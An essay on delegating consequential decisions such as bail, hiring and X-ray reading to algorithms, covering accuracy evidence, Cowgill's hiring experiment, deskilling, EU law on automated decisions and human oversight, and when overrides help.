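Formulas usually beat people by a modest margin. In the median study comparing them with clinicians, formulas are right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%, according to a summary by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quoted on the blog Conversable Economist. That difference matters a great deal over millions of patients, but a society could reasonably accept slightly worse decisions in return for something else it values.

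In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi argue that handing a decision to a machine changes what the decision is about. Facts that are easy to count displace those that are not, and records show what people did but not why. One of their examples is magazine rankings of law schools, which schools and critics attack as crude but people use because a single number makes choosing easier. They also think that decisions about people's lives involve emotion and moral judgement, which algorithms aren't yet capable of and may never be.

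A person might matter for at least four reasons:

- **Attention.** People want someone to listen to them before deciding something important about their lives.
- **Explanation.** Someone who loses his liberty or his livelihood should get reasons that he can understand and dispute.
- **Appeal.** Records contain mistakes, and someone must have the power to correct them and change the decision.
- **Responsibility.** Someone should have to answer for a decision that ruins a life.

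These are all good reasons to involve a person, but not all of them require a person to make the original decision. A court could let an algorithm make the first decision and have a bail judge hear appeals. With a six-cue points formula, the applicant can see exactly which facts counted and by how much, which is a better explanation than many people can give. Complex models are harder to explain, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this opacity may be one reason courts rarely use machine learning. Even a person who stays in charge can take less responsibility for the decision. If Albright is right, Kentucky's bail judges became more lenient because the recommendation allowed them to share the blame.

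Individual attention is the strongest reason to have a person make the first decision, but Dawes disputed it. He overheard a woman complain that a university had rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview, and ask how it could tell what she was like. Dawes thought it couldn't, with or without an interview. Her college grades recorded three and a half years of work, and he thought it was conceited, and therefore unethical, to believe that half an hour's conversation would be fairer. He added that a committee that makes an exception for one applicant with a low score must reject someone with a higher score, who might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

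This argument is strong for admissions, where the number of places is fixed and an interview adds little. It is weaker when the person affected knows something decisive. One defendant in Manchanda and colleagues' Texas study had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, and a court has to give him a chance to say so. Dawes also considers only whether the decision is accurate and fair, but some people may want a hearing even if it doesn't change the result.

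Individual attention also makes decisions less fair, because different people pay attention to different things. The strictest fifth of New York's bail judges released about 22 percentage points fewer defendants than the most lenient fifth, so at least 22 of every 100 similar defendants would have gone free before the lenient group but not the strict one, depending on who was working that day. Someone jailed for that reason has grounds for complaint even if both groups predict equally well. One blogger, writing at Conversable Economist, would prefer an algorithm if someone he loved faced a bail decision and he did not know who the judge would be.

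An algorithm can distinguish cases only by the cues it uses. A formula with no cue for custody treats a man who missed his court date because he was in custody the same as a man who ignored his. That is unfair, as is treating similar cases differently. A court can reduce both kinds of unfairness by letting people contest the facts behind a decision and applying the same rule to every case once the facts are settled.

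### What full delegation costs later

Delegating a decision completely may look right when an institution compares people and models today, but one danger is that over the years people lose the skill that made them useful as a check. Kahneman and Klein concluded that experts need long practice with prompt feedback. If a model reads every routine X-ray, young radiologists will never see the thousands of normal ones that teach them to recognize an abnormal one. Hospitals that keep radiologists only for difficult cases may, after a generation, have nobody who is good at them. This loss matters more if the model may fail in ways that only a skilled person would notice, and less if the model is so much better that nobody needs to check it. An institution can protect the skill by having people decide some routine cases without seeing the model's answer, though this takes time and slightly reduces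 accuracy.

The other danger is that the model stops learning, which human inconsistency can help prevent. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, explains how this works in hiring. A firm's records show how applicants performed only if the firm interviewed them. Suppose recruiters dislike applicants from little-known colleges, and 1,000 of them apply. If the recruiters are perfectly consistent, they interview none of them, and a model trained on the records cannot learn that the recruiters are wrong. If the recruiters are inconsistent and interview 2% of them, the firm has 20 results. If eight of the 20 (40%) pass, compared with 25% of other applicants, a model can begin to correct the recruiters' bias.

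Cowgill calls noise and learning complementary for this reason. According to his model, algorithms trained on past decisions can remove a bias only if the decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise they copy the bias or make it worse. He tested the idea at a large company hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm to predict who would pass its interviews, and in a randomised experiment the algorithm overruled experienced recruiters' choices about whom to interview.

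Applicants whom the algorithm chose and the recruiters would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than applicants whom both chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer and 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive once hired. The interviewers did not know who had chosen each applicant. The gains came from unusual applicants whom the recruiters had judged inconsistently in the past, such as those without prior experience, a referral or a degree from an elite college.

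Inconsistent decisions later help show what would have happened if the firm had chosen differently, although they do not help the applicant or the firm at the time. The New York study also depended on inconsistency, since Kleinberg and colleagues could compare strict and lenient bail judges only because the judges disagreed. If every court in the city had followed a single algorithm, nobody could have used that method to find out how good the algorithm was.

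A model that takes over completely therefore learns only from its own choices. If it wrongly rejects a group of applicants, it gets no data on how they would have performed. A firm can avoid this by interviewing a small random share of the applicants the model rejects, which Cowgill says is a much more efficient way to learn than relying on recruiters' erratic choices. He notes that people sometimes regard deliberate randomisation as unethical. This is a serious objection to jailing someone by lottery, but a weak one to giving a few extra applicants an interview.

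### What the law requires

European Union law limits full delegation. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law with suitable safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

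Adding an official who signs whatever the computer produces may not be enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's automatic scoring can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to make a loan.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many that screen job applicants or judge whether people can repay a loan. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As passed, the Act applied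 these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

American courts have also relied on the person who makes the final decision. Solove and Matsumi describe a Wisconsin defendant who objected to the use of a risk score at his sentencing, partly because the score rested on statistics about other people. Allport had made much the same objection to formulas in 1942. The state's Supreme Court rejected the challenge, reasoning that the score only gave the judge "more complete information".

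### Does a right to override help?

These rules assume that a model's decisions are safer when a person can overrule it. The evidence on accuracy mostly suggests the opposite. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study made less accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that courts often override risk tools and that there is little evidence about when this helps. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) studied the officers who prepare risk assessments for American bail hearings and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures that have little to do with knowing more about a defendant.

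But the laws cover several powers, and some are more useful than others. The right to contest a decision lets the person affected start the review, and that person often knows the kind of fact the model lacks. The man who missed court because he was in custody, for example, can prove it. An override based on a fact like this is much closer to Meehl's broken-leg case than one based on an official's feeling that a score is too high.

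Appeals favour people with lawyers, money and confidence, who will use them most. They may also correct mistaken detentions more often than mistaken releases, because almost every jailed defendant has a reason to appeal, whereas prosecutors, where they can challenge a release, have to decide which cases are worth the effort. If the model's cut-off already reflects the harm done by each kind of error, a court that mostly grants one kind of appeal will unintentionally shift it.

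The power to stop a system guards against a different danger, that a model will repeat the same mistake in every case it handles. Nobody can detect such a mistake from one file, but an overseer who compares results across thousands may notice that rejections have doubled in one district since an update, and can stop the system until somebody finds the cause. This is a better use of a skilled person than asking them for a second opinion on every case, at least where the model is clearly more accurate.

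A court or firm that keeps a general right to override the model can record the outcome of each override, and after a few hundred it would know whether its staff were among the few who improve on the model. A court's records will be more complete for overrides that free people than for overrides that jail them, because it can't observe what a jailed person would have done if released.

### Questions to ask before delegating a decision

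The answers will differ between a bail hearing, an X-ray and a job application, and sometimes between two hospitals that use the same model.

1. How bad is each kind of error, who suffers from it, and does the model's cut-off reflect that?
2. Does the model predict what the decision is for, or only something that was easy to record?
3. What did the developers assume about people whom past decision-makers jailed, rejected or left untested, and how much of the gain is left on the worst assumption?
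4. Has anyone used the model on real cases, and did the outcomes improve?
5. What do the people now making the decision know that the model doesn't, and how often have they been right when they disagreed with it?
6. Can the person affected see the facts behind the decision, correct them, and reach someone with the power to change the result?
7. Who will notice if the model makes the same mistake everywhere, and will that person still have the skill to recognise it?
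8. Will the institution keep deciding some cases in another way, so that it can find out when the model is wrong?
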